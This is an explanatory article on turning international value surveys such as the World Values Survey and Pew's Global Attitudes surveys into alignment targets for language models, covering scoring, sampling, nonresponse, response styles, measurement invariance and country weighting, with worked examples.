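# Combining international value surveys into a target for AI alignment

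## What does it mean to build a value target from survey answers?

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems behave in ways that people want and can endorse. Most of their work now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and researchers often describe such a model as "aligned with human values". To check that description, or to make it true, they need a *value target*, a written account of human values that developers train a model towards or researchers score it against.

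International value surveys are a common source for value targets. Interviewers ask people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, work, politics and morals. The surveys reach people outside AI companies and provide numerical data. To turn that data into a target, someone has to decide whose answers count, how much each one counts, and what to do when people disagree. Different decisions produce different targets from the same interviews.

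### From "human values" to a questionnaire

*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) sorts alignment goals into three levels of increasing ambition. A model aligned with human instructions carries out the task it is given. A model aligned with human preferences also does so in a way people like, which it infers from their reactions. Alignment with human values adds an explicit standard of good and bad, meant to hold for humanity as a whole.

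Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that following users' instructions is not enough. If a model helps each political campaign win votes, competitive pressure may lead it to produce persuasion so strong that it damages public debate, even though every user got what they asked for. The paper splits the wider task of alignment into eliciting values from people, reconciling those values into a target, and training a model on that target. It requires the target to be a "data structure that can be turned into an objective function", meaning a formula that scores the model's behaviour with a number that training can raise or lower. Words like "justice" and "family" don't meet this requirement, because nobody can compute how far a chatbot is from justice. A table of percentages easily meets it, and I suspect that explains much of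 the appeal of surveys.

The World Values Survey (WVS) is an academic programme independent of governments and companies. Its 2017–2022 round covered 66 countries and more than 80,000 respondents, according to *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Most of the interviews took place face to face.

Question 149 in that round is short enough to serve as a running example. The interviewer says that most people consider both freedom and equality important, then asks, if the respondent had to choose, "which one would you consider more important?" The options are "Freedom" and "Equality". The interviewer can also record "Don't know", but only if the respondent volunteers it. Interviewers are instructed to explain that no question has a right or wrong answer.

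### Comparing people's answers with a model's

The *response distribution* is the share of a population that chooses each answer to a question. In the World Values Survey (2024) data file for the United States, 1,972 people chose freedom and 600 chose equality. The share choosing freedom is therefore 1,972 / 2,572, or 76.7%, excluding the 24 people who gave no usable answer. In the World Values Survey (2024) files for Türkiye and Nigeria, most people in Türkiye chose equality (1,356, against 996 for freedom), while most in Nigeria chose freedom (880, against 348 for equality). These raw counts illustrate the arithmetic, but the catalogue warns against reading them as estimates for whole populations. A proper estimate would use the survey's weights, which correct for groups that the sample over- or under-represents.

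A language model's counterpart is its *output distribution*, the probabilities it gives to each possible answer. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, obtained it by showing a model the question with lettered options and reading off the probability of each letter as the next piece of text. They ignored all other continuations and rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model gives "A" (freedom) a probability of 0.32, "B" (equality) 0.18, and all other continuations 0.50 together. Dividing each letter's probability by their sum, 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50, yields 64% for freedom and 36% for equality.

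| | Freedom | Equality | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model | 64.0% | 36.0% | – |
| United States | 76.7% | 23.3% | 12.7 points |
| Türkiye | 42.3% | 57.7% | 21.7 points |
| Nigeria | 71.7% | 28.3% | 7.7 points |

The distance between the two rows is the share of answers that would have to move from one option to the other for the rows to match. Reversing the scale, so that a higher number means a closer match, gives an *alignment score*.

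Real models' answers can differ from people's much more than this one's do. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a model to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave the strong economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of respondents in the United States and 83.08% in Russia chose it.

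The model's distribution of answers depends on how researchers measure it. They can read the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, have it answer many times and count the responses, or ask it to state percentages. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn against treating these three measurements as interchangeable.

### How human judgments get into a model

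A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Developers then *fine-tune* it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, and a language model uses them to compare answers.

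Ordinary training already relies on the judgments of a reference group, but that group is rarely sampled from a wider population. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the comparisons used in training usually come from a small set of paid contractors, instructed by an even smaller set of company employees. The feedback for the model that Durmus and colleagues tested came mainly from North Americans. A survey lets developers choose the reference group deliberately.

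Survey answers can also enter the training directly. Cao and colleagues turned WVS results into examples such as this one: the model receives the question of how interested someone from Andorra is in politics, together with four options, and the correct output is the Andorran response distribution, which runs 15.16% "very", 29.02% "somewhat", 28.31% "not very" and 27.51% "not at all". Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another:

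$$\text{Loss} = \sum_i P_{\text{human}}(o_i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{human}}(o_i)}{P_{\text{model}}(o_i)}$$

Here $o_i$ is the $i$-th option. The loss is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the four Andorran options has a loss of about 0.03 (with natural logarithms). A model that puts 97% on the most popular answer, "somewhat interested", and 1% on each of the others does much worse, with a loss of about 1.92.

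Training a model to predict individual survey answers can narrow the range of answers it gives. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned models on examples that paired a short description of a person with the option that person picked. The most accurate model predicted more answers correctly than before fine-tuning, but its answers had only half the spread of the human answers.

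### Scoring, simulating and setting norms

Researchers put survey data to three uses that are easy to confuse, because the tables of percentages look the same in each.

*Scoring* means measuring how closely a model's answers match those of some group. The score is descriptive, and whether a high score is desirable depends on the group and the question. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe and say developers should not optimise it indiscriminately, noting that a close match to a group with racist views would be undesirable. Durmus and colleagues likewise say they measure which perspectives a model over- or under-represents and do not prescribe how it should reflect human values.

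*Simulating* means using a model in place of survey respondents, so that social scientists can try out a questionnaire or a policy without paying for thousands of interviews. A simulation succeeds if it predicts people's answers accurately. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned their models for this purpose, and they caution that even the best are still too inaccurate to rely on.

*Setting a norm* means deciding that the model should answer as the survey respondents did, or in some way derived from their answers. Only this use treats the percentages as a standard for what the model should say to its users.

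An item from the WVS shows how much simulating a population differs from guiding an assistant. Respondents rate, from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"), whether it is acceptable for a man to beat his wife. A simulator that never produced a rating above 1 would be inaccurate for any country where some people give higher ratings, and Ziaei included the item in the test because of this kind of cultural sensitivity. An assistant that fit the same data equally well, by telling a matching fraction of its users that wife-beating is sometimes fine, would be a disgrace.

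Experiments also show that how closely a model's answers match a population's can depend on what the model is asked to do. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 WVS questions to four models and measured the distance between their answers and those of people in the matching country, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt mentioned no country, the average distance for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 0.343. It was almost the same, 0.336, when the model was told that the user came from the country. Asking the model to answer as a person from there reduced the distance to 0.313, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer reduced it to 0.270. Prediction also worked best for two of the other three models, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the wording made almost no difference. A model may therefore contain usable information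 about a population's opinions that its default answers do not reflect. Whether they should reflect it is a normative question, on which the paper is explicitly agnostic.

In practice, measuring a model against survey answers is hard to separate from treating those answers as a norm. Publishing an alignment score gives developers a reason to improve it, and once they train a model to raise the score, they have adopted the survey answers as a norm, whether or not anyone meant to.

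### The decisions inside every target

Anyone who builds a value target from a survey has to make at least four decisions, and any they don't mention are made by default.

The *reference population* is the people whose answers the target is meant to describe. It could be all humans, the adults of one country, or the women over 65 in that country. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a national average and an estimate for one age group are different targets even when both come from the same interviews. Dropping "don't know" answers and refusals also narrows the population to people who had an opinion and were willing to state it. On question 149, this removes 0.9% of the American sample and 2.6% of the Turkish one.

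The next step is to choose the *weights*. Equal-country weighting counts every country the same, population weighting counts each country in proportion to its population, and pooled weighting counts every respondent the same. Pooled weighting has odd effects, although it sounds the most democratic. For example, Türkiye, with 2,415 interviews, would count about twice as much as Nigeria, with 1,237, even though Nigeria has more than twice as many people.

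The *summary* is what the builder keeps of the answers. Wu and Bodhwani give the invented example of a survey on whether a city should expand its car-free streets, in which 50% answer "expand broadly", 30% "expand with exemptions" and 20% "keep current access". Numbering the options 1 to 3 and taking the average gives 1.7, a position between the first two that nobody was offered. Under distributional matching, the model would give the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A consensus target is a single answer that is widely acceptable across groups. That might well be "expand with exemptions", if people on both sides would accept it, even though only 30% chose it. The survey percentages can't settle this because they record only first choices, not what else people would accept. Wu and Bodhwani also describe a model that sets out all three positions for the user, which requires knowing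 which views people hold but not how common each one is.

The last choice is the *measure of closeness* between a model's answers and a population's. Suppose everyone in a population answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". One model always answers "a fair amount", and another always answers "not at all". A measure that only counts mismatched answers rates the two as equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps each answer would have to move, so the first model is one step off and the second is three.

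These choices can determine whether a model is judged to be aligned. For example, two analysts, Ana and Bola, might assess the imaginary model from the table, with its 64% for freedom. Both use the three countries' answers, weight the countries equally and measure distance in the same way. Ana first combines the countries into one population, in which 63.6% choose freedom. The model's figure differs by 0.4 points, so she reports that it is almost perfectly aligned with humans. Bola measures the model's distance from each country separately and gets an average of 14.0 points. Bola adds that the model favours the option most respondents in Türkiye rejected, and reports that it is not aligned with people there.

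Ana and Bola both did the arithmetic correctly, but Ana treats humanity as one population and Bola treats it as several. The data don't determine which approach to use. Their results can differ by much more than they do here. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A, and a model that swaps the two percentages. Ana's method would give an error of zero, because the overall figure is 50% for both the people and the model, while Bola's would give an error of 60 points in each group.

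## Are the surveys good enough to speak for humanity?

Ana and Bola disagreed about arithmetic, but both accepted the interview answers without question. A survey percentage describes a country only if the people who answered resemble the people who didn't. Comparing percentages between two countries also requires that respondents in both used the answer scale the same way. The better international surveys recruit fairly representative samples, at least where anyone has checked. It is much less certain that a 7 out of 10 means the same thing in Jordan as in Japan, and specialists have been arguing about this for at least a decade.

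### How survey teams choose people

The large surveys aim for a *probability sample*, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Because selection is random, statisticians can estimate how far a result is likely to be from the truth. In a quota sample, interviewers must find, say, fifty women under 30 and fifty men over 60, and they take whoever is willing. The resulting mix of ages and sexes looks just as good, but nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included. According to the University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, not every non-probability sample is biased, but the risk is extreme.

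In the World Values Survey (WVS), national teams design their own samples within common rules. For wave 7 (2017–2022), the target population was adults who had lived in a private household in the country for the previous six months, whatever their nationality. A team might draw districts at random, then households within each district, then one adult in each household. The rules required each country's sample to be as precise as a simple random sample of 1,200 people. This figure fell to 1,000 for countries with fewer than two million inhabitants and rose to at least 1,500 for large, diverse ones such as China and Brazil. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned samples that fell short of these requirements.

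Some respondents answered without meeting an interviewer face to face. The documentation for GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which merges the WVS with its European sister survey, lists postal questionnaires in Japan, Australia and New Zealand, and web and telephone interviews in the United States. People tend to give more respectable answers to an interviewer in person than on a form, so some of the measured difference between Egypt and Japan may come from the survey method.

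Older data are less reliable. Guidance for earlier WVS waves, preserved in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), allowed for countries using "some form of quota sampling". The WVS's sister survey, the European Values Study (EVS), also accepted quota samples in its first waves and has required probability samples only since 2008, according to its *EVS Methodology*. Anyone who builds a value target from the long time series, to see where human values are heading, is therefore mixing quota and probability samples.

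The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, runs the Global Attitudes surveys, which supplied part of the data for Durmus and colleagues' test of language models. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports on the spring 2026 round, for which 42,151 people in 36 countries were interviewed between 8 February and 13 May. Pew describes its fieldwork in *Survey Mode and Sample Design*. Where there is no address register, interviewers follow a "random walk", visiting homes at set intervals along a route, such as every fifth one. They then pick one adult in the household at random, whether or not that person is in, and usually try up to three times to interview them. In countries with good telephone coverage, Pew dials random numbers instead. It does not use online panels that people sign up for themselves, because it doubts that they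 are representative and knows of no established way to check their accuracy across countries.

The European Social Survey has some of the strictest rules. Its document *Weighting* states that the survey uses only probability samples. The survey also publishes separate weights for each correction, so users can see what each one does. It covers only Europe and a few neighbours, so it can't describe humanity. It is more useful for showing what good practice achieves where registers are complete and money is available.

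### How much of the world does one wave cover?

The World Values Survey describes itself as covering "almost 120 societies or nearly 95% of the world's population", and other descriptions put the figure at more than 90%. These figures are for all waves since 1981 combined, and no single wave comes close to them. They include everyone who lives in a country that has ever taken part, even if the last interviews there took place in the 1990s.

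Wave 7 has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS. About 6.4 billion of the world's 8.0 billion people, or 80%, live in these places, based on the United Nations' population estimates for 2022. India and Uzbekistan were added only in the final update in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, so any value target built from an earlier release of wave 7 left out Indians. Without these two countries, the share falls to about 62%.

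| Survey round | Countries and territories | Respondents | Share of world population living there |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS wave 7, final release | 66 | 97,220 | 80% |
| Wave 7 merged with the European Values Study | 92 | 156,658 | 84% |
| WVS wave 8, provisional, April 2026 | 24 | 40,960 | 25% |
| Pew, spring 2026, including the United States | 37 | 45,658 | 54% |

According to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*, Wave 8 began in January 2024 and its organisers planned to finish in 2026. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used the provisional file of April 2026, which has 40,960 respondents in 24 country samples but none from China, India, Brazil or Russia. Flanders and Nungsari warn that the samples are not a probability sample of the world, even with the countries weighted equally. More European countries should follow, since the *Cooperation agreement*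 (European Values Study and World Values Survey Association, 2023) provides for a joint European survey in 2026.

The surveys cover some regions better than others. Wave 7 reached four countries in sub-Saharan Africa (Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe), home to a little over a third of the region's people. It has no data from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania, South Africa or any of the Gulf monarchies. It also lacks France and Italy, but the European Values Study asks nearly the same questions there, while no survey does the same for Tanzania. Pew's 2026 round omits China and Russia, and its team could interview Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem but not in Gaza.

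A country's presence in the data doesn't mean that everyone in it could have taken part. The WVS doesn't interview people living in prisons and barracks, or children, and about three in ten people worldwide are under 18. The South Korean team left out Jeju Island because fewer than 1% of the population live there (World Values Survey Association, *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*). That omission hardly matters, but language excludes more people. WVS rules require a translation into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speak. In India, Hindi is the only first language above that threshold, and all the interviews were in Hindi, the mother tongue of only about 44% of Indians. In Pakistan, the documentation lists only Urdu, which is the first language of about 7%, though many more people speak it. Most Tamils and many Sindhis therefore count towards the 80% even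 though they had little chance to take part.

Interviews in the same wave can also be years apart. The first interviews of wave 7 took place in Bolivia in January 2017 and the last in India in July 2023, with a pandemic in between. Ukrainians answered in the summer of 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion. Pew works much faster, but three weeks into its 2026 fieldwork, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Wike and colleagues found signs that opinions of the United States worsened in some countries as the interviews went on. Attitudes to religion or child-rearing probably change more slowly, but a value target drawn from wave 7 still combines answers given in rather different circumstances.

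### The people who don't answer

Even a perfect sampling plan fails if the wrong people refuse. The size of the damage follows from a formula that Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, take from the statistician Jelke Bethlehem:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,\pi)}{\bar{\pi}}$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is a person's probability of taking part once selected, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average of that probability. The covariance measures how strongly people's answers are related to their probability of taking part. Suppose half of a population trust strangers and half don't. The trusting half take part 60% of the time and the others 40%, which is plausible because the interviewer is a stranger at the door. The covariance is 0.05 and the average response rate is 0.5, so the bias is 0.10, and 60% of respondents trust strangers compared with 50% of the population.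 If both halves had responded at 20%, the response rate would have been much lower, but there would have been no bias.

Checking for this bias is hard, because nobody knows what the refusers would have said. Jabkowski, Cichocki and Kołczyńska (2023), in *Multi-Project Assessments of Sample Quality in Cross-National Surveys*, used a neat way round the problem. Take only the respondents who live in a two-person household with a partner of the opposite sex. In the population, exactly half of such people are women, so a good sample should contain close to half. The test score is the distance from one half, divided by the size of error that chance would produce:

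$$\text{Bias score} = \frac{|\hat{p}-0.5|}{\sqrt{0.25/n}}$$

With 200 such respondents, of whom 58% are women, the score is 0.08 / 0.035, or about 2.3. Chance alone would rarely produce a score above 1.96. The score goes up if women are easier to find at home, or if interviewers settle for whoever opens the door.

The paper applied the test to 1,125 national surveys carried out between 2002 and 2016 by four European projects. About 75% passed or only just failed. The remaining 25% is a high failure rate, because only about 5% of flawless samples would fail. The worst results came from Slovakia in the European Social Survey, the project with the strict rules. The Slovak team scored 0.56 and 0.94 when it drew names from a government register of residents, then 11.16, 11.52 and 10.15 after it switched to having fieldworkers list the households in an area. Postal surveys in France and the Netherlands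 also did badly, probably because the household decides who fills in the form.

Response rates have been falling for decades, which has led some pollsters to give up on probability samples. *Against All Odds* looked at 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020 to see whether falling response rates had made the samples worse. In the European Values Study, the average response rate fell from about 65% in 1999 to 49% in 2017, and in the European Social Survey it fell from 61% to 51%. The bias score didn't rise, and its estimated trend was very slightly downward and indistinguishable from zero. Throughout the period, between 20% and 25% of the surveys in each project scored above 1.96.

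These results are good news for people who use European data, but with some large qualifications. The test detects only biases that affect the balance of men and women, so a survey that missed every devout couple in the country would still pass. The 776 surveys were also the best-documented ones, and the selection excluded quota samples and any survey that let interviewers replace people who refused. Neither study includes the WVS. The later one includes its European counterpart, the European Values Study, but the results don't show how well interviewers in Iraq or Zimbabwe picked their respondents.

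Some survey interviews may never have happened. Slomczynski, Powałko and Krauze (2017), in *Non-unique Records in International Survey Projects*, searched 1,721 national surveys, with 2.3 million respondents in 142 countries, for people whose every recorded answer matched another respondent's. In a questionnaire with a hundred or more questions, that should almost never happen by accident. They found 5,893 such records, about a quarter of one percent of respondents. The records were concentrated in 162 surveys, so the problem is serious in a few national samples but absent from most.

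### What weights can and cannot repair

Survey organisations correct for missing people with *post-stratification weights*. They compare the sample with official statistics on characteristics such as age, sex, education and region, then count each respondent from an under-represented group as more than one person. Suppose half of a country's adults are under 40, but only 30% of the sample is. If 80% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer freedom to equality, the raw sample gives 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52% for freedom. Giving each younger respondent a weight of 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 and each older one 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 raises the result to the correct 60%.

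It is correct because the young people who answered were typical of young people. In the trust example, if trusting people are more willing to take part within every age group, both sexes and all levels of education, the weighted estimate is still 60% instead of 50%, even though the sample's demographic profile now matches the census. Jabkowski and colleagues make a related point about quality checks. Once a sample has been weighted to contain the right share of women, finding that share proves only that the weighting worked.

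This weakness is a problem for values research because willingness to talk to an interviewer is itself related to trust, civic feeling and perhaps religion. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 87% of the panel members invited to the American part of its 2026 survey took part, but that the response rate is 3% once people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out are counted. That leaves room for such effects. The European results show that low response doesn't prove bias, but those surveys had response rates around 50%, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the finding holds when rates are very low.

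Weights also need trustworthy population figures. The European Social Survey takes its figures from the European Union's Labour Force Survey. But when World Values Survey interviewers started work in Nigeria in December 2017, the country's most recent census was eleven years old, and Lebanon's dated from 1932. Weighting also can't add people who had no chance of selection. Counting Kenyans more heavily doesn't make up for missing Tanzanians unless we assume that Kenyans' answers can stand in for theirs.

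### Answering when the government may be listening

In some countries people have good reason to give a stranger the officially approved answer. Researchers use a *list experiment* to estimate how often this happens. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and report how many they agree with, without saying which. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as support for the government. If the averages are 1.6 and 2.2, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has revealed whether they do.

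Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states*, ran four list experiments in an online survey in China. Support for the regime was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher when people were asked directly than when they were asked through lists. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) found a much smaller gap in Russia. Its list experiments put support for the president in early 2015 at about 80%, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. It also found signs that longer lists can artificially lower the estimate, so part of the Chinese gap may come from the method.

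Fear of the authorities distorts answers to some survey questions more than others. Few people in Beijing risk anything by saying that family is important to them, but questions about democracy, confidence in the government or the place of religion in law can be risky to answer honestly. Several of these are among the questions that people would most like an AI system to handle well. Random errors partly cancel when answers are averaged across many respondents or countries, but fear moves answers towards whatever the authorities approve of. A model trained to match those answers learns the approved position as if it were the public's.

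### Does a 7 mean the same thing everywhere?

Even when interviewers find the right people and everyone is sincere, respondents differ in how they turn an opinion into a point on a scale. Some people like the ends of the scale, some avoid them, and some agree with almost any statement. Psychologists call these habits *response styles*. *Response Styles in Cross-National Survey Research* (Harzing, 2006) compared 26 countries and found large differences between them. It also found that people chose the middle of the scale more often when they answered in English than in their own language.

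Two imaginary countries, P and Q, show the effect. People in both hold the same opinions about a statement, but in Q, half of those who would have chosen either end of the scale consider that immodest and choose the answer one step closer to the middle. The last column scores the answers from 5 for "strongly agree" to 1 for "strongly disagree".

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Average |
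|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 3.5 |
| Country Q | 20% | 40% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 3.4 |

The averages barely differ, because the people moving down from the top nearly balance those moving up from the bottom. But the response distributions differ by 30 points, and by the same measure Americans and Turks differ by 34 points on freedom and equality. A model that reproduced country P's answers perfectly would look badly misaligned with country Q, even though people in both countries agree about everything. On a more one-sided question, the averages differ too. If 80% in P strongly agree and 20% agree, P scores 4.8 and Q scores 4.4.

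Merging the answers into "agree", "neither" and "disagree" makes the two countries identical again, at 60%, 10% and 30%. This precaution is easy to take, but it loses the difference between mild and strong opinions. It also doesn't correct for people who agree with everything.

*Measurement invariance* is the condition that a question measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. The usual test needs several questions about one underlying attitude, such as tolerance, and assumes that each answer depends on that attitude in a simple way:

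$$x = \tau_g + \lambda_g\,\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the recorded answer, $\eta$ is the person's real attitude, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The loading $\lambda_g$ is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude in country $g$. The intercept $\tau_g$ is the answer someone in that country gives if their attitude is zero. If the loadings are equal across countries, researchers can compare how attitudes relate to other things, such as income. To compare average attitudes, they also need equal intercepts. Otherwise a country may score half a point higher only because its translation of the question sounds more agreeable.

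Translation and answer options can distort results by more than half a point. Wave 8 of the WVS asks whether artificial intelligence is good or bad for humanity, and lets people answer that they have never heard of it. Flanders and Nungsari report that 4,730 respondents gave that answer, but none in Morocco or Singapore, which may reflect how the questionnaire worked there rather than universal familiarity with AI. Another 1,963 said they didn't know. How the analyst treats these people can change the estimated share of a country's respondents with a view on AI by up to 32.4 points. Pew Research Center (2026) similarly keeps some of its 2023 results from India in a separate table, because the number of people giving no answer was too different for a direct comparison.

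### The dispute over comparing values at all

The WVS's best-known products are indices that combine answers to many questions. Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values, for example, uses twelve questions about personal autonomy, gender equality, the right to choose in matters such as divorce and abortion, and people's say in public affairs. Ronald Inglehart, who founded the WVS, used two such indices to map countries. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested Inglehart's and Welzel's indices for invariance and concluded that they are not comparable across the full range of countries. If so, a high score in Sweden and a low score in Egypt aren't on the same scale, and neither the map nor a world average means very much.

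Welzel and Inglehart (2016) replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that the test was the wrong one. It assumes that a hidden attitude causes the answers to rise and fall together. They regard their index as defined by the parts it adds up, more like the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Nobody rejects that index because income and schooling are more closely related in one country than in another. They judge their own index by whether national scores relate to other things, such as democracy, as theory predicts, and the scores do relate in that way.

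Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) added a mathematical argument in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*. When nearly everyone in a country answers close to one end of a scale, the answers can't vary much, which limits how strongly they can correlate with answers to other questions. Suppose people in two countries are asked yes-or-no questions about whether they accept divorce and homosexuality. If half the people in the first country accept divorce and the same half accept homosexuality, the two answers correlate perfectly. If half the people in the second accept divorce but only 5% accept homosexuality, the correlation can be at most 0.23, even if everyone in the 5% also accepts divorce. In an invariance test, the questions would appear to work differently in the two countries, even though respondents may have understood them in the same way.

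Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They object that Welzel's side never properly justified treating values as a sum of parts, and that doing so makes it harder to tell whether any part is faulty. They also point out that statistical models designed for ordered categories can solve the problem with the ends of scales. Their most damaging argument is against using correlations with democracy and other outside facts to defend the index, because a correlation between countries already presupposes that the national scores are comparable. If people everywhere had the same values but respondents in democracies felt freer to choose the liberal end of the scale, the index would still correlate strongly with democracy, because it would be measuring differences in candour.

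Welzel and colleagues are right that failing the test doesn't prove that people understood a question differently. But Meuleman and colleagues are more convincing that the failure can't be ignored, since a score can be wrong in a way that correlations with outside measures don't reveal.

For value targets, the distinction between rankings and levels matters more than who won the debate. Welzel's defence, if it succeeds, supports statements like "Swedes hold more emancipative values than Egyptians, and this goes with democracy". A value target needs more than that, because it treats 42% in one country and 42% in another as the same amount of agreement. It also usually works with single questions. The standard invariance test depends on comparing several questions, so it can't show whether the individual WVS items used for training are comparable across countries.

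Averaging across countries then mixes opinions with habits of answering. In the one-sided example, P scores 4.8 and Q scores 4.4, so their average is 4.6, even though everyone holds the same opinion. Giving Q more weight lowers the "human" score without anyone's opinion changing. The surveys are still useful, because some gaps between countries are too wide for any plausible response style to explain, and a question with two options, such as the one about freedom and equality, has no extreme answers to avoid. But a difference of a few tenths on a ten-point scale, or of a few points in an alignment score, is too small to support much of a conclusion.

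### The people behind AI preference data

An alternative is to ask people directly what they want from an AI model. Two large datasets do this with a much broader range of people than the contractors who usually provide such feedback. They are useful to compare with the WVS because their strengths are nearly the opposite.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe the first in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, through an online platform for research participants. Participants filled in a questionnaire about themselves and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many of them about values or controversial subjects. They saw several models' answers side by side and rated each one. The researchers matched their samples for the United Kingdom and the United States to the census. The samples from other countries are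 small. Even with those two countries included, the average is 20 people per country of birth, while the WVS requires at least 1,000 per country. Participants also had to be online and able to converse in English.

In PRISM, the ranking of the 21 models changed with the group of people rating them. Participants' backgrounds also affected what they chose to talk about, which makes these differences harder to interpret, since a model may do well with one group because that group asked easier questions. A developer who picks a model based on one narrow group's ratings may leave other groups with a model they like less.

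*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that covers only the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy, but in greater depth and in several languages. The researchers first surveyed representative samples from all five countries, 15,000 people in total, about which of several answers to a question they would prefer. People's preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models did. The researchers then collected almost 200,000 comparisons for the dataset.

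Neither PRISM's sample nor Community Alignment's would meet Pew's standards for representing the world. PRISM's participants volunteered, and Pew doesn't accept self-selected samples. Adding more volunteers doesn't solve this. The Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars, collected about 40 million decisions, but its results represent only the site's visitors. Community Alignment covers five countries with about a quarter of the world's people, most of them in India. But participants in both datasets judged real chatbot answers, so no one has to guess how an opinion about divorce on a ten-point scale should translate into advice for a user whose marriage is in trouble.

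Zhang and colleagues also found that the answers people compare, which usually come from a single model, tend to resemble each other. Better sampling of people can't fix this. If a user asks whether to move abroad for a job or stay near ageing parents, and every answer recommends following one's ambitions, a person who puts family duty first can only choose the best-written version of advice they reject. The data then record agreement where there was none. To address this, Community Alignment prompted the model for a set of answers that deliberately differ in the values they express. With these more varied answers, standard training methods became significantly better at learning what different people wanted.

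## How much does the weighting of countries and people change the answer?

If a value target is to describe humans in general, the national samples have to be merged, flaws and all. The usual way is a weighted average, which statisticians call a mixture:

$$P(y) = \sum_g w_g\,P(y \mid g)$$

Here $P(y \mid g)$ is the share of group $g$ that gives answer $y$, and $w_g$ is the group's weight. The weights add up to 1. Computing the sum for every answer option gives the full response distribution. The groups are usually countries, but they could also be age groups or religions.

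Equal-country, population and pooled weighting differ only in $w_g$, the weight given to country $g$. Equal-country weighting gives each of the $G$ countries a weight of $1/G$, population weighting uses the country's share of the total population, and pooled weighting uses its share of the interviews.

### A majority that depends on the weights

Suppose interviewers in three imaginary countries ask whether newspapers should be free to mock religion. Country A has 1.4 billion people and 1,000 respondents, of whom 30% agree. Country B has 300 million people and 2,500 respondents, of whom 60% agree. Country C has 10 million people and 1,200 respondents, of whom 90% agree.

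| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-country | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Population | 81.9% | 17.5% | 0.6% | 35.6% |
| Pooled | 21.3% | 53.2% | 25.5% | 61.3% |

Under two of the schemes, a clear majority of people want newspapers to have this freedom, but under population weighting nearly two thirds don't. So a developer could train a model towards either position and truthfully cite the same 4,700 interviews.

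Pooled weighting gives a result close to equal-country weighting here, but only by chance. If A's team could have afforded 5,000 interviews and B's only 500, the pooled figure would have been 43.0%, even with no change in anyone's views. Real sample sizes are just as arbitrary. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) lists the sample sizes for 59 countries in wave 7 of the WVS. Canada has 4,018 respondents and China 3,036, so pooling gives Canadians more influence than the Chinese, who outnumber them by more than thirty to one. The problem is smaller in the Gallup World Poll, which typically has 1,000 respondents in each country (Gallup, 2025), so pooling is nearly the same as weighting countries equally.

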